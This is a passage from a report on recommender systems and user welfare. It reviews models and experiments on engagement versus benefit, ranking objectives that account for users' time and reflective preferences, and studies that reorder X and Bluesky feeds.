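Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study users who have no inner conflict. Each time a user opens the app, the system offers two items, and the user chooses the best of the two items and an outside option. Popular items have the same moderate value to everyone. Niche items have a high value to a few people and a slightly negative value to the rest. For example, if one user in a hundred loves them, they are worth 99 to that user and −1 to each of the others, for an average of zero. A random element makes individual choices vary.

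In a model by Besbes and colleagues, the company counts only whether a user picks something, so a pick that brings 99 units of delight counts the same as any other. They prove that when lovers of niche items are rare enough, the company maximizes engagement by always showing everybody two popular items. If a popular item is worth 1, users pick one about 84 per cent of the time. Discovering that someone loves niche items could raise that person's rate to almost 100 per cent at most, while testing a niche item on anyone else lowers the rate for that round to about 76 per cent.

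The proposed alternative first offers one item of each kind, then goes back to offering two popular items if a user's choices suggest that they don't love the niche kind. For most users this takes a single round. The table compares this alternative with the feed that maximizes engagement. The discount factor is the weight the company gives each round relative to the one before.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
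|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present round counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

If real feeds worked like this, a patient company could hardly argue that helping users was too expensive. But the size of the gain depends on the assumption that each enthusiast gains more when enthusiasts are rarer. Those few people receive nearly all of the 53 per cent gain, while everyone else loses a little in the trial round. Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with other distributions of taste, in which the company didn't know the values in advance. They found a similar gap when few enough users liked niche items.

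Users in this model always take the best option available to them, so even the feed of popular items meets the no-loss duty. Someone who objects to that feed on behalf of the hundredth user would have to appeal to something closer to a best-interests duty.

### What it costs to steer a feed

Perhaps users could correct the feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective system determines whether they engage with an item, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm recommends the item with the highest predicted engagement. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting, and the platform gains more from playing the singer.

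Say a calm song is worth 10 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the singer now costs 8, but it teaches the algorithm to play calm songs from then on. Over five rounds, accepting the singer every time brings 5 × 8 = 40. Refusing once and then hearing four calm songs brings 0 + 4 × 10 = 40. Refusal therefore pays only for a listener who looks more than five rounds ahead. In general, the required horizon is

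r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the item the user really wants and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the listener would have to look more than twenty rounds ahead. So users have least reason to correct the small losses, even though those can add up over years. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts whatever comes, and the algorithm goes on playing the singer.

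The burden also depends on other users. The formula applies when most people's behaviour pushes the algorithm towards the tempting item. If enough listeners also want calm music, their combined behaviour can make the algorithm offer it from the start, so steering is hardest for people with unusual wishes.

A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, helps. Suppose the click lowers the listener's payoff by 1 unit and the singer's songs hold attention for twice as long as calm ones. The listener can click and still play about half of the singer's songs while the algorithm learns. The listener then gets 4 − 1 = 3 from the first round instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

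X's "not interested" button is a signal of this kind. But Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A real button helps much less if the company hides it in a menu or gives it little weight. Milano and colleagues worried about users who are empowered only in name, and the required horizon is one way to measure how much real power users have.

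### Whether the reflective self is right

Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. The impulsive system also gets value from each item, but they don't count this toward the user's benefit. Suppose Ana gets 0.5 units of enjoyment from each unwanted item. At p = 0.9 the nine unwanted items would add 4.5, turning her loss of 4 into a gain of 0.5. Someone who thinks benefit is good experience has to count that enjoyment, so the same session can be bad for Ana on one account of benefit and mildly good on another.

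People also make mistakes when they reflect. A man who plans to answer work emails until midnight every night may be better off when a football match distracts him. Plans, like survey answers, can come from guilt or from a wish to seem serious.

Not everyone, moreover, probably has a single reflective self to consult. On Sunday morning Ana resolves to read novels all week. On Thursday, after a long shift, she calmly decides that an hour of funny clips would do her more good. Neither judgement is an impulse, and the model doesn't specify which of them defines v and W. Shirali can treat the listener at work and the same listener at leisure as two types of user with different aims, but that doesn't help when two calm judgements concern the same evening. The two-system picture assumes a consistent planner whom impulses keep interrupting. But slow thinking also depends on mood and on how a choice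 is presented, so there is little reason to expect that removing the impulses would leave one consistent set of wishes.

A more demanding standard has the same difficulty. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. The far-sighted system in Kleinberg and colleagues' model only has to predict how a visit will turn out, but a company using this definition would have to guess what users would choose under hypothetical conditions. Each added condition requires more guesswork.

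The model is easier to defend if it treats reflective wishes as evidence of what is good for a person rather than as the definition of it. When Ana's plans, her later regrets and her willingness to set a time limit all agree, they are fairly good evidence that the unwanted items were bad for her. Her wishes may also matter because she is entitled to decide how to spend her evening, even if more clips would have cheered her up.

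### Estimating the hidden numbers

The models prove that engagement can rise while benefit falls. How often this happens on real feeds depends on the values of p, q, v and W, which Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate for any platform. These values are hard to estimate from engagement data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures how much engagement the company's recommender adds but makes no precise claim about viewers' welfare, because different explanations of the same choices have different implications for welfare.

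Brown would rather ask users than rely on their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues are slightly more optimistic about using behaviour, provided a company looks beyond session length. One useful measure is how many people visit at all. A user whose outside option is worth 1.2 per item instead of 1 gains 1.8 from a visit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 the same user would lose 1.8, and so stays away. The average session among those who still visit rises from 11 items to 14. A company that studied only its visitors would record this as a success, although it had only kept the users with the weakest outside options.

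Surveys after each session can also help, but comparing long sessions with short ones can mislead. At p = 0.8, the model gives an average net benefit of about −0.3 for sessions of nine items and 4.4 for sessions of thirty, because long sessions happen mostly when the user is truly interested. A company might conclude that longer is better and raise p further, although moreishness has already deprived the average visitor of four-fifths of the possible benefit. It would learn more by changing the feed for a random group of users and checking whether engagement and survey answers moved in the same direction.

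Kleinberg and colleagues also model break reminders, treating a break as an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the user's interest intact. Suppose every tenth item is a break that takes as long as any other item but has no value or moreishness. At p = 0.8, Ana's benefit rises from 1 to 1.3. At p = 0.5, it falls from 4 to 3.1, because the breaks mostly interrupt things she wants to see. If many users leave right after a break, the content is probably very moreish.

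In practice, reminders to stop watching can increase use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomized experiment on a major short-video platform, which promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed by boosting them in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned this from their response to the reminders, and gave them more.

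Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model can't represent this, because it assumes that the mix of content doesn't change in response to what users do. A celebrity video is also a poor example of an item that tempts nobody. The experiment doesn't establish that users were worse off, since the recommender may have found something they really liked, but that explanation seems less likely for people still watching at three in the morning.

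The model also assumes that the user does not change. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) uses an older economic model in which past viewing builds up an "addictive stock" that fades over time and affects later behaviour. If months of use raised Ana's p from 0.5 to 0.8, her benefit would fall from 4 to 1 without any change in the content. A company that tested a new ranking for two weeks could miss most of that loss.

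## Ranking objectives that count user benefit

Recommenders usually work by scoring items, so writing a duty to benefit users into one requires a score that includes benefit, either alongside the chance that the user taps the item or instead of it. Researchers have published several such scores since 2021. They differ mainly in what they treat as evidence of benefit, and each fails when that evidence is misleading.

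### From duties to formulas

As before, B is the user's benefit from the feed, O is the benefit of the outside option over the same time, and G is the company's gain. All three depend on which ranking the company picks. The table gives one way, devised for this report, to write each duty as an instruction to a ranking system.

| Duty | What the system maximizes | Limit on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
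| No-harm | G | B ≥ 0 |
| No-loss | G | B − O ≥ 0 |
| Fair-return | G | B − O ≥ s × (B − O + G), where s is the user's fair share |
| Best-interests | B − O | None, except perhaps enough G to keep the service running |

The no-harm, no-loss and fair-return duties let the company maximize profit within a limit, and only the best-interests duty changes the company's goal.

Suppose Ana opens a video app when her outside option is worth 0.5 units a minute, and the app has three videos for her.

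| Video | Chance she clicks | Minutes | Benefit if she watches | Expected minutes | Expected benefit | Expected benefit net of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a celebrity feud | 0.6 | 12 | 3 | 7.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| B, a guitar lesson | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| C, her nephew's first steps | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The last column multiplies the chance of a click by the net benefit, which is the benefit minus 0.5 units for each minute. A system that maximizes expected time ranks the videos A, B, C. One that maximizes expected benefit ranks B first, the feud (A) second and C third. A system that uses net benefit ranks B first and C second and drops the feud, because the feud gives Ana 3 units in twelve minutes and her outside option would have given her 6.

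Suppose the company earns 0.25 units for each minute she watches and has room for one video. Under the no-harm duty, it can show the feud, which earns it 1.8 on average. The no-loss duty rules out the feud, so the company shows the guitar lesson and earns 0.75. It would also show the lesson under a best-interests duty.

A stricter fair-return duty can leave the user worse off. If Ana watches the lesson, she gains 4 and the company gains 2.5, so her share is 62 per cent. That is enough if a fair share is half, but if it is 70 per cent, the company has to show the clip of her nephew instead, which gives her 86 per cent of a much smaller total. Because a company can raise a user's share by shrinking its own gain, the rule would need some way for the company to pass part of that gain to the user instead.

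It also matters whether a limit applies to each item or to the whole visit. If Ana sees all three videos and clicks on each with the chances in the table, her expected net benefit is 0.15. A no-loss limit on the visit would therefore let the company include the feud, because her expected gains from the other two videos outweigh the expected loss from it.

### Limits when the company is unsure

A company never knows B or O exactly, so it has to decide how confident it must be. Uğurel and Yabe study this problem for recommendations of places to go, such as restaurants and parks, where people pay for a disappointing suggestion with a journey. They define net benefit U as the value of the activity minus the time and money that the journey costs, and propose two tests:

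- Recommend a place only if Pr(U ≥ 0) is at least α.
- Recommend a place only if the user's expected regret is at most ε, where regret is the net benefit of the best available place minus that of the recommended one.

If no place passes, the system recommends nothing. The probability test resembles a no-harm limit, although it already counts travel time against a place. The regret test is stricter than a no-loss limit in one way, because it compares a recommendation with the best place in the city, which may be somewhere the user would never have found. The tolerance ε offsets some of this strictness.

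Uğurel and Yabe tried both tests on 250 simulated residents of an invented city. An ordinary recommender left 39.7 per cent of them worse off than in a matching run without recommendations, and 43.8 per cent better off. With a lenient regret test, 31.3 per cent were worse off and 51.8 per cent better off. Stricter limits did not always help. Average benefit fell once α rose above 0.6, and at 0.9 the system withheld every recommendation, leaving people to their own choices, which were worse on average. The percentages depend on how the simulated residents behave, but the same trade-off applies to feeds, where a company that recommends only what it is nearly certain about will also withhold a lot that people would have been glad to see.

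### Trusting one signal more than the rest

All these formulas need an estimate of what an item is worth to the user. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to get one from behaviour without assuming that every tap means approval. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and want the system to maximize

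P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

To learn how each behaviour relates to V, they need one behaviour, which they call an anchor, whose relationship to V they are willing to assume. For notifications on Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

An invented example shows how a trusted signal can be used to interpret another. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2 per cent of them, but never on one they value. They therefore press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they don't value. Suppose also that they press it on 2.8 per cent of the notifications they click. If clicking an unwanted notification doesn't change how likely users are to press the button, then 2.8/4, or 70 per cent, of clicked notifications are unwanted, compared with half of all notifications. A click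 would then be evidence that the user didn't value the notification.

That result seems wrong, and Milli and colleagues got a similar one from real data on three days of notifications and millions of users. Their explanation is that people often click to find out what something is, and only then ask to see less of it. Suppose that users who click an unwanted notification press the button 8 per cent of the time. Then only 2.8/8, or 35 per cent, of the clicked notifications were unwanted, and a click is a good sign after all. In the real data, adding this link between clicks and button presses to the model raised the estimated chance that a user valued a clicked notification from 0.316 to 0.652.

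The finished model estimated the chance of value at 0.772 if the user watched a video, 0.836 if they followed a link and 0.932 if they replied. It can also account for combinations of behaviors that a weighted sum can't. For example, a long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.906) but weak evidence if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (0.641).

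A bad anchor makes all of these estimates unreliable. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as a positive anchor, but people also "like" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. "See less often" has a less obvious weakness, because someone who can't stop reading about a celebrity feud is unlikely to press it at that moment, and the model would treat that as a sign of value. The model also puts the chance of value at 0.948 for anyone who lingers over a tweet for more than twelve seconds, which is higher than for a reply, though some of those people probably looked at the tweet without valuing it.

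The other assumptions can also lead the method to count engagement as value. To estimate how clicking depends on value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. But they warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the extra clicks would count as evidence of value whether or not users were glad they had clicked.

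V does not include the outside option either. Ana can value a notification and still wish she had kept reading her novel. The method is therefore more useful for estimating B than for meeting a no-loss duty. Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure, including agreement with surveys. They tested one of the five, by checking whether the model ranked the behaviours in a sensible order.

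### Counting returns instead of minutes

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), written by four researchers who worked at Meta, looks at when people come back. It starts from the two-system picture of the user and adds the assumption that a session that appealed only to impulse may bring someone back soon, but the effect fades quickly, whereas a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer.

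In their model, the rate at which a user returns is

μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over the user's past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The user would visit at rate μ without any past sessions. A session's moreishness causes a₁ extra visits on average, and its usefulness causes a₂. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂. Seismologists use the same kind of model, called a Hawkes process, for earthquakes that set off other earthquakes.

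The table compares a mostly moreish session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) with a mostly useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). It uses the fading rates from Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, 4 and 1, and treats one unit of time as a day.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
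| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sessions lead to the same number of extra visits but at different times, so a company that only counted returns could not tell them apart. The system uses the timing of many visits to estimate which features of items each user finds moreish and which useful, and then ranks items by usefulness alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times are enough to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different speeds and the user's sessions are varied enough. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds are unlikely to meet this condition because they adapt to recent visits.

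The tests used only simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave those users the most benefit possible, while ranking by a mixture of usefulness and moreishness gave them about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. One test used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take about 280 years at ten visits a day. A real company would therefore have to pool data from people it believed to be alike.

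Habit is the main danger, because the method depends on impulsive effects fading fast and Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model. In the experiment that paid people to cut their phone use, participants were still spending less time on the apps several weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that habits fade over weeks rather than hours. The model would count a slow-fading habit as usefulness and recommend more of whatever had formed it. It would also wrongly count Ben's daily use of TikTok as usefulness, though he returns because everyone else on campus is there.

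A careless choice of target makes this worse. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase its daily active users by making each session leave users wanting more.

A company that wants people to return may even show them less. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Interest plays the part of the prey: heavy use eats it up, and it recovers during breaks. Let k be the share of requests that the system answers with content and not with a break, and c the rate at which use dies away, relative to the pull of the recommendations. In the long run, the equations make the rate of requests proportional to

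(1/k) × (1 − c/k)

With c = 0.25, a system that never suggests a break gets 0.75, and one that suggests a break half the time gets 1. With the second system, people open the app a third more often but see a third fewer items. That may well be good for them, but the system suggests breaks only because they increase visits. If c were above 0.5, breaks would only reduce visits, so the system would suggest none, however tired the user was.

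### Temptation and recommending nothing

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) propose withholding recommendations for the user's sake. One of the three ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. A system that recommends only the most worthwhile items can fail because nobody chooses them.

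In their model, every option has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. The options include one outside option, which varies by occasion. The system's objective is to maximize the enrichment of whatever the user ends up doing, on the platform or off it. If Ana goes back to her novel and it is the better choice, that counts as a success.

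Anwar and colleagues give the examples of a user who would otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising for an exam. The table adds invented numbers to these examples, with w = 0.25. Gambling has an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 4.5, and revision has an enrichment of 10 and a choice score of 4.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result for the gambler | Result for the student |
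|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |

The gambler does best when shown the science show, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling. The student does best when shown nothing, or a lecture so dull that they return to studying. Adding an option can also do harm. If the system shows the gambler cat videos next to the science show, they choose the cat videos and get 2 instead of 6.

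Planning a whole evening of recommendations sounds much harder than choosing one, but Anwar and colleagues prove that the system can simply choose the best item for each round in turn, provided it knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. If P is the chance that the user picks an item, u its enrichment and ō the average enrichment of the outside options, the value of recommending it is

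P × u + (1 − P) × ō = ō + P × (u − ō)

The last term is the chance of a click times the net benefit, as in the final column for Ana's three videos. An item is worth recommending only if u is greater than ō.

The system estimates enrichment and temptation by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. It estimates how tempting outside options are from how often people reject its recommendations. It can't observe how enriching those options are, so Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys to find the average. They also assume that an outside option's enrichment is independent of how tempting it is.

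That last assumption can cause serious mistakes. Suppose a person's outside option is equally likely to be gambling or revision, so that ō is 5. A programme with an enrichment of 6 and a choice score of 4.2 is tempting enough to replace revision but not gambling. The formula gives it a value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, which is better than the 5 from recommending nothing. In fact, the person watches it when they would have revised and gambles the rest of the time, for an average of 3, which is worse than recommending nothing.

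In simulations with 1,000 users, the method gave people more enrichment than rankings based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Where the platform's items were better than the alternatives, even ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment, because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site, but MovieLens doesn't record what people turned down, so they simulated the choices. The outside options in this test were other films, so it gives little idea of how well the method would work when the alternative is sleep or homework.

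They think their model suits Netflix and YouTube better than X or Instagram. On a social feed, people take in a post almost as soon as it appears, so the system has hardly any separate choice to influence.

They argue that the design serves what users themselves want and so is not paternalistic. They predict that users would always choose it over an engagement feed if a company asked them at the start. Offering that choice would be a good idea and would also test the prediction. The prediction follows only if the part of the person that answers is the part that cares about enrichment.

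### How creators respond

Unlike these designs, *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) tries to account for people who make videos for a living and study what the ranking rewards. It assesses each user behaviour by how faithfully it reflects value, how noisy it is and how well it stands up to creators' strategies. The behaviour that best signals value may be a poor choice if creators can easily inflate it.

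Creators and users can exploit each of these designs. A creator can end every video on a cliffhanger, so that viewers come back the next day and the system credits the video with lasting usefulness. Creators can also beg for high ratings. Opponents of a politician can agree to press "See less often" on everything the politician posts.

Penalizing viewing time defeats the familiar trick of padding a video. If the uncle who filmed Ana's nephew stretches the clip from one minute to five without adding anything, its expected viewing time rises from 0.5 minutes to 2.5, and a system that maximizes time will promote it. Its expected benefit after the time penalty falls from 0.75 to −0.25, so a system that applies the penalty will drop it.

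Anwar and colleagues expect their objective to encourage creators to make better work, because it shifts viewing towards enriching items. That is plausible, but their simulation contains no creators who could respond. Such responses are also hard to test on a real platform, because a creator usually makes the same video for everyone, even when the company shows different rankings to two groups of users.

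### Who sets the price of a minute

The 0.5 units a minute in Ana's example decided which videos she saw. Other prices would have given other feeds.

| Price of a minute | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | B, A, C |
| 0.2 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | B, C |
| 0.8 | C, B |
| 1 | C |
| 2.5 | Nothing |

A company that rewards its recommender for viewing time is in effect putting a negative price on that time. If the law required a positive price but let the company choose the number, an advertising business would have good reason to choose 0.2, and the feud would come back.

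Economists often base the price of a person's time on their wages. Uğurel and Yabe set each simulated resident's value of time as a fraction of their hourly pay, then adjust it for how much they mind travelling. This works reasonably well if the system also measures benefits in money, since richer people will usually pay more for a good evening. It goes wrong if benefits come from a measure such as a satisfaction survey, where everyone uses the same scale. Suppose a banker and a cleaner rate a long, mediocre video equally. The system would then show it to the cleaner and not the banker, because it puts a lower price on the cleaner's time.

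Users could decide for themselves how much a minute of their time is worth, but no single number suits all of it. Suppose Ana's minutes are worth 0.1 on a delayed train and 1 at bedtime, and she gives the company 0.5 as a compromise. On the train, the system withholds the feud, which would have given her a value of 3 for minutes worth 1.2. At bedtime, it offers her the guitar lesson, which gives her 9 for minutes worth 10. She might do better to set two or three values for different times of day, or to tell the app when she wants to go to sleep.

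The rest of the feed also matters, because the tenth clip is rarely as good as the first, and a system that scores each item separately can't account for this. If the app had ten clips that were all as good as the one of her nephew, she could get 20 units from them in the ten minutes that the lesson takes. Subtracting from each video's score the value of the videos it displaces would then push the lesson down and eventually fill the feed with one-minute clips.

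### Objectives in plain language

People find it hard to put a number on a minute, but most can say what they want from an evening. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm", and add it to the ordinary score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted signal) + w × v

Here v is an estimate of how well the item fits the request, and w sets how much the request counts against everything else.

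A large language model could judge v directly, but it would have to read every candidate item for every request, and a large platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead had language models invent requests and judge how well films matched them, which gave 220,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models to imitate those judgements. One turns a request into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a film, and multiplying the two lists gives v. The platform can compute the films' numbers in advance, so each new request needs only one run of a model.

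Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system with their own ratings. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using written requests and the usual genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They had already seen 5 per cent of the suggestions with requests and 15 per cent without. They marked about the same number of films as interesting either way.

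This is encouraging but limited evidence. The participants were film enthusiasts looking for a film, which is very different from scrolling through a feed late at night. Carroll and colleagues also set w at 0.995, so the user's request almost entirely determined the ranking. A company that earns money from engagement would probably choose a much lower value, and users might then write careful instructions that barely affected their feeds. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could let users set w themselves.

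A company can learn things from a user's written request that its other data leave out. If Ana writes that she is trying to finish a novel and only wants news of her friends, she has told the company about her outside option without putting a price on it. But the system scores one item at a time, so it could fill her feed with friends' news and still keep her there for an hour. Even if she asked to stop after twenty minutes, no single post would break that request. Carroll and colleagues leave requests about the whole feed, such as an even split between two kinds of item, to future work.

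## Experiments that reorder the feed

Several research teams have changed the order of people's real feeds and measured the results. Most worked without the platforms' help, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear, sends their text to the researchers' server and displays them in the order the server returns. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, researchers don't need an extension because Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users.

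Unlike the deactivation experiments, these studies change little besides the ranking. They are mainly relevant to the best-interests duty, which concerns the choice between available rankings. If two rankings take up the same amount of Ana's time, her outside option is worth the same under both, so researchers can compare them without knowing how much she values her novel. But researchers can't tell from this comparison whether either ranking meets the no-loss duty, because the novel might have been better than both.

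### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing tweets for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two lists mixed together. The table gives the difference between the engagement list and the chronological list, in standard deviations.

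| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues assumed that Twitter keeps whatever brings people back, so they expected its ranking to make readers happier and less angry. The ranking made readers happier but also angrier.

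Users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter chose, but a difference of 0.06 would move a tweet from the middle of a list of 100 up only about two places. That is a small advantage, given that Twitter could draw on the whole network while the unselected tweets came only from accounts the user followed. For political tweets, users preferred the unselected ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer.

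The researchers then built a third list from the users' answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. The new list contained less anger and hostility than the engagement list, and users had felt happier and less angry about the tweets in it.

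This last result follows partly from the method, because the same people's answers about the same tweets were used both to build the list and to evaluate it, and people tend to want more of what pleases them. Nobody used the new list as a feed. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it had been selected by engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other political side to choose from. As *Paper Skygest* (2026) points out, custom feeds on Bluesky avoid this problem because they can draw on every post on the network.

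### Users' values and what X promotes

Researchers can also ask people about their values in general instead of about each post. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 about a standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition, pleasure and achievement. They used a language model to rate how strongly posts from the accounts these users followed expressed each value, then identified which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

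They compared people's values with the promoted ones by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. For n values, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose there were only four values. Ana ranks them, from first to last, caring, nature, pleasure and tradition, while the feed promotes tradition most, then caring, pleasure and nature. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/60, or −0.4.

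The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. But the values that X promoted had a slight negative correlation with their own (−0.150), more so for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote those that expressed caring and dependability.

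Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values (−0.070). If people argue with posts they dislike, and X treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show them more of those posts.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. X has also changed its ranking since. In August 2026 its former head of product, Nikita Bier, told users that X now gives predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post comes from a friend, according to 404 Media.

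A post that conflicts with someone's values may still be worth their time. A person who cares about nature might well want to read an argument for building a road through the local forest, especially if the council is about to vote on it.

### Feeds that users specify

Some of the same researchers have built a ranking that follows users' values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user gives each of the 19 values a positive or negative weight. The software scores each post by combining these weights with a language model's ratings of the post. If Ana gave caring a weight of 1 and dominance −1, an offer to help a neighbour would rise and a boast about humiliating a rival would fall.

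In one experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire that set the weights. In another, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their X feeds change. Participants then saw the new and original feeds without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less easily when they had combined several values.

The new rankings were very different from X's. On average, about 53 per cent of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two random orders. This corresponds to an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

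Users can recognize that a feed has been reordered as they asked and still be no better off with it. Epstein also warns that feeds ranked by values might do little more than echo people's tastes, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked the more useful question of which feed people preferred. Their 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed they would like. The researchers then randomly assigned some to an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics that belonged in it and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The rest got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. A language model turned the descriptions into feeds of real Bluesky posts.

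Of the people who were interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 29 per cent preferred the feed from their first description and 23 per cent were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interview split almost evenly between their two feeds, so the interview seems to have helped more than a second attempt alone. It helped most when the first description had left out a personal preference, such as how much sarcasm someone wanted in a feed of light-hearted posts.

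The comparison was with each person's own first attempt, so the result doesn't show that people would choose such a feed over X's, or still like it after a month. But it suggests that a company wanting to follow its users' wishes would need to do more than give them an empty text box.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

In a longer test, William Brady and co-authors recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users and randomly assigned each to use one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do. The second showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of the small number of extreme users who post the most.

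The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more political content and moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3 per cent for political posts alone after the election. The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Brady describes the overall experience as "comparable, and in some respects better", so the gain was probably modest.

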